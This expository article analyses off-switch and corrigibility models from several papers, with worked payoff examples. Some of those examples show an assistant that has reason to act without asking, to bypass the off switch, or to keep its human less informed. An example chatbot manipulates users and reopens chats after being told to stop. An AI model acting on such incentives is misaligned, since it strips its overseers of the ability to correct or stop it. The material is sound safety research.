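Asking is free in the original game. Suppose instead that it costs 0.05 because it takes up the human's time. The action is worth +1 if it is harmless and −1 if it is harmful, and the robot puts the chance of harm at p. If the human always judges correctly, the expected payoffs are

- acting alone: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p
- asking: (1 − p) − 0.05 = 0.95 − p

The robot does better by asking than by acting alone if p is above 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, asking yields 0.85 and acting alone yields 0.80, so the robot asks. At 1 per cent, asking yields 0.94 and acting alone yields 0.98, so it doesn't ask.

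Now suppose that 10 per cent of such actions are harmful, and that the robot has a sensor that raises an alarm in 10 out of 11 harmful cases and never in a harmless one. If there is no alarm, the chance of harm is

(0.1 × 1/11) / (0.1 × 1/11 + 0.9) = 1 per cent

and the robot is right not to ask. But if the sensor jams and never raises an alarm, silence tells the robot nothing, and the chance of harm is still 10 per cent. A robot that doesn't know about the fault still calculates 1 per cent and acts alone. It expects 0.98 and gets 0.80 on average.

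Human mistakes also make asking less worthwhile. If the human wrongly stops a fraction e of harmless actions and wrongly allows the same fraction of harmful ones, asking is better than acting alone only when p is above e + 0.05. With an error rate of 6 per cent, the robot would no longer ask at a 10 per cent chance of harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for other kinds of human error and for any belief the robot has about U.

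### When the agent sees things the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption. Each player sees only part of the situation, and both want the same outcome. Asking still carries no penalty, and the human is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies, one for each player, with the highest expected payoff.

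In their main example, a human wants an AI assistant to help her delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. Another agent has written the code to delete the files. It is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Doing nothing is worth 0, and running the code has these payoffs:

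| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its waiting. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she stops it. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so she allows it. The two versions are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 1.

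The players do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits for permission only when the code is modern. The human can then infer from a request that the code is modern, so she allows it on version 2.0 and stops it on version 1.0. The four cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, an average of 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well. The assistant therefore has a reason to bypass the off switch even though it shares the human's goal and she never reasons badly.

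If the assistant could tell her what kind of code it had, it would have no such reason. It could always wait, and she would run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observations redundant if they add nothing to what the human's observations already reveal about the state. Formally, the assistant's observation is independent of the state given the human's. They prove that the assistant can then always wait without lowering the expected payoff, even if the human sees only part of the situation. If the human's observations are redundant instead, the assistant never needs to wait.

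A robot can therefore have very poor sensors and still lose nothing by deferring. If its camera also feeds the operator's screen, and a bad cable adds noise only on the robot's side, the robot's observations are redundant no matter how bad the noise is. Deferring may lose something when only the robot can read the noisy sensor, because even a poor reading may contain something the operator doesn't know.

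### More information and less deference

These results suggest that an assistant would defer more if the human knew more or if the assistant knew less. Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to both.

For a better-informed human, they change the file deletion game so that there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
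| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of the version number. She stops the code if the digit is 1, because running it is then worth −0.75 on average, and allows it if the digit is 2. The assistant always waits for her decision, and the expected payoff is 1.

If she sees the whole number, she can allow the code on version 1.1, which gains 3 points if it is code B. But if the assistant also waited with code A, she would allow that on version 1.1 too and lose 2 points. Over the three versions, waiting with code A would now yield a total of 1, while running it without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, so the assistant runs it without asking. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, and the assistant waits half as often.

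The example of a less-informed assistant is closer to a sensor fault. A programmer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and her assistant sees whether her code has few, some or many bugs. All six combinations are equally likely. The table shows what it is worth to let the assistant try to fix the bugs:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

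An assistant that can tell all three levels apart waits if there are few or some bugs, and fixes many bugs without asking. When it waits, novices accept its help and experts refuse it, so the expected payoff is 11/6, the highest possible. If the assistant can't distinguish "some" from "many", its help in this combined category is worth (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 on average to an expert, so it fixes the bugs without asking in both cases. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, still above the 3/2 from always waiting. The assistant now waits in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

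In the file deletion game, the human has to infer from a request what the assistant has seen. Real people may not do this, and finding the best pair of policies is computationally hard in general, so Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what a request reveals. Both counterexamples still hold. In another example, giving this human more information lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so an assistant trying to get the best outcome for her would have a reason to keep her less informed.

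### How an extra message can reduce deference

Garber and colleagues also let the players exchange messages before they act. If the assistant has enough different messages to report everything it sees, it can always wait. If it has too few, adding another can make it wait less.

In the example, the assistant sees A1, A2 or A3, and the human sees one of four equally likely things, B1 to B4. A1 and A2 each have probability p, which can be very small. The table gives each payoff already multiplied by the probability of its column, so the expected payoff is the sum of the cells in which the action goes ahead, divided by 4.

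| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| B4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant can't send any information, it does best by always waiting. The human then allows the action only when she sees B4, and the expected payoff is 30/4. With two messages, the assistant can wait in A1 and A2, tell her which of the two it sees, and act alone in A3. This raises the expected payoff to 39/4, but the assistant now waits with probability only 2p. With three messages, it can go back to always waiting.

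With these numbers, however, the assistant could also get 39/4 by always waiting, if it used one message for A1 and the other for both A2 and A3. The published example shows only that waiting less can be as good as always waiting. The general claim still holds, because raising the entry for B3 and A3 from 1 to 1.5 makes it strictly better to wait less, while always waiting remains best without messages.

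Messages from the human can increase deference. In another of the paper's examples, letting her send one of two messages raises the expected payoff from 1 to 1.3 and makes the assistant wait in 40 per cent of cases instead of 20.

Each new observation or message lets the players carry out the action in a combination of cases that they couldn't single out before. The best new combination may require the assistant to wait more or less often. Garber and colleagues do not determine how common their counterexamples are in real situations.

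### Knowing that a sensor is poor

Garber and colleagues assume that both players know the structure of the game, including how likely each observation is in each state. The assistant that can't tell "some" bugs from "many" therefore knows that it can't, and bases its decision on the average of the two. It waits less, but its decision is still the best it can make given what it observes.

An agent lacks this knowledge if its sensors fail in a way that its model of them does not include, as in Åslund and colleagues' infected MDPs. The jammed alarm shows the difference:

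| Sensor | Real chance of harm when silent | Chance the robot calculates | Robot's choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1% | 1% | Acts alone | 0.98 |
| Jammed, and the robot knows | 10% | 10% | Asks | 0.85 |
| Jammed, and the robot doesn't know | 10% | 1% | Acts alone | 0.80 |

The unknown fault lowers the average score by only 0.05 per decision here because a harmful action loses just 1 point. If it lost 4 points, the robot would still act alone at a calculated risk of 1 per cent, but it would average 0.50 instead of 0.85. Above 5 points, it would ask even at 1 per cent. A large enough penalty can therefore make a somewhat overconfident robot ask, but if a fault lowered the calculated risk further, the penalty would have to be larger still.

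Designers can partly account for an unknown fault by including the possibility in the robot's model. With the original payoffs, the robot asks only if it puts the chance of a jammed sensor at 42 per cent or more. A working sensor stays silent in 10 cases out of 11 and a jammed one always does, so each silent reading multiplies the odds of a jam by 1.1. A robot that starts with a 1 per cent chance of a jam begins to ask after about 45 silent readings in a row. The human's answers then provide further evidence, because she stops the robot about ten times as often as it would expect with a working sensor.

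A robot that rules out a jammed sensor never starts to ask, no matter how long the sensor stays silent. An attacker could fool even a robot that suspects a jam by triggering an occasional alarm, because under the robot's model an alarm would prove that the sensor works.

The same problem affects beliefs about what people want. Carey and Everitt (2023) note in *Human Control* that an agent that learns a person's values from her behaviour may ignore her instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about those values. She then can't use instructions to correct the error.

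### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt define a form of human control that does not depend on the agent being unsure. They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

1. **Obedience:** the agent shuts down whenever the human asks it to.
2. **Vigilance:** the agent makes sure that she asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse on average than stopping it.
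3. **Caution:** shutting the agent down leaves her no worse off on average than a neutral baseline of 0.

They prove that she then does at least as well on average as the baseline. Whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks for a shutdown and the agent obeys. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is worth at least 0.

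The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. To meet these conditions, it must not manipulate a user who would be better off leaving, open a new chat window when she tells it to stop, or make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do harm.

An agent with false beliefs about the world can still meet all three conditions, so corrupted observations do not rule out the guarantee. But the human then has to judge how the agent actually behaves, including what it does when a sensor jams. She can remain vigilant even with little information by asking for a shutdown more often than necessary, though she then loses the work the agent would have done. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the constant supervision this requires may be impractical.

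Vigilance doesn't prevent every harmful action either. Suppose the robot's alarm is jammed and the human knows only that one action in ten is harmful. Letting the robot continue is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, so she doesn't have to stop it. All three conditions can hold while the robot does harm in 10 per cent of cases.

Carey and Everitt also describe "shutdown alignment", in which the agent shuts down when it needs to, with or without an instruction. This requires less supervision, but a robot with a jammed alarm would not recognise when it needed to shut down.

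### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a goal in its own right. His agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with the largest weight on the first and the smallest on the last:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off.
2. Access to the switch: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
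3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well it could achieve a range of other goals.
5. The task reward, which lies between −B and B.

The weights are α₁ to α₅, and one of the conditions on them is

α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + B·α₅

Waiting scores 2α₁ more than acting alone. Under this condition, that is more than the agent could gain from truthfulness, low impact and the task combined. Nayebi proves that the best policy is then to wait after every observation. Garber and colleagues' counterexamples no longer apply, because the agent waits whatever information it has.

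False observations do not affect the deference score either. The score depends only on what the agent chooses, so an agent with a jammed alarm waits just like one with a working alarm. Nayebi's remedy therefore protects the decision to defer from unknown corruption, which uncertainty alone does not.

However, the agent also asks when it doesn't need to. If the penalty for asking is counted in the task reward, an agent that always asks gets 0.94 per silent reading instead of 0.98 when the alarm works, and 0.85 instead of 0.80 when it is jammed. Always asking therefore earns a higher average reward only if the alarm is jammed in more than 44 per cent of silent readings. If a harmful action lost the agent 4 points instead of 1, this threshold would be about 3 per cent.

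In the file deletion game, an agent that always waits silently gets a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi allows messages, so the agent could truthfully tell the human which code it has, which would raise the payoff to 2. Without a good way to communicate, ranking deference first can lower the payoff considerably.

Corrupted perception still affects some of the other scores. Nayebi judges a message by the true state as well as by the agent's observation. If an agent with a jammed alarm tells the human "there is no danger," the message may be false without the agent knowing it, and the human may allow a harmful action as a result. "My alarm is silent" would be true and safer. The agent also uses its own beliefs about the state to predict whether the off switch works, so a false observation could keep it from noticing that the switch is broken.

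Nayebi proves that an agent can defer perfectly and still do harm on average. To rule this out, he relies on Carey and Everitt's result and assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutting down is worth at least 0 on average.

He also considers agents that learn the five scores imperfectly. If the learned total differs from the true one by at most ε_model in every possible history, and the agent's planning falls short of the best by at most ε_ctrl, the probability of a failure in a single step is at most

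C · (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where C is smaller if the gaps between the weights are larger. A failure means that the agent doesn't wait, lies or has an avoidable impact. Because ε_model is the largest error in any history, a single unforeseen fault could make the bound useless.

Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. But he proves that if an attacker can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate these requirements. Designers can check for violations only over a limited number of steps.

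### Learning when to ask

Always waiting is impractical for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) instead lets the agent learn when to ask. It adds a layer of control to a finished agent whose policy no longer changes. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" or "ask" and, at the same time, the human chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the finished agent's proposed action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and she oversees. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead.

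In the main design, the AI and the human receive the same reward. In a gridworld experiment, both lost 50 points for an unsafe action, 0.1 when the AI asked and another 0.1 when the human oversaw. Ignoring any delay, oversight is therefore worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent.

Overman and Bayati prove that, with this kind of shared reward, there is a safe pair of policies with the lowest possible oversight cost if the players can avoid unsafe actions at all. Neither player can safely reduce that cost by changing policy alone.

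They also limit how much worse the finished agent can do at its task. If each correction loses at most ε compared with the original policy, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 10 points, the same as the reward for reaching the goal in the gridworld. If the human shuts the agent down instead of correcting it, the bound applies only when shutting down is almost as good as continuing.

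The agent had learned an efficient route through the gridworld before the researchers added lava in three places along it. The simulated human could recognise danger but had no information about the goal, so it corrected the agent by picking a random safe action. Unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, the agent asked and the human oversaw in about 28 per cent of steps.

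The second experiment used 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked the human at 99.4 per cent of the risky points and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. These results show that two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a busy person would oversee the AI at the right moments.

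Neither the theorems nor the experiments cover corrupted observations, because both players know the true state. If a faulty position sensor showed a safe corridor when the AI was next to lava, the AI would choose to play, and the human's decision to oversee would have no effect. Overman and Bayati leave out forced overrides to study when an agent defers by choice, so the human cannot interrupt the AI in any state where it chooses to play. In Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, by contrast, a stop signal that reaches the agent takes effect with probability θ, whether or not the agent thinks it needs help.
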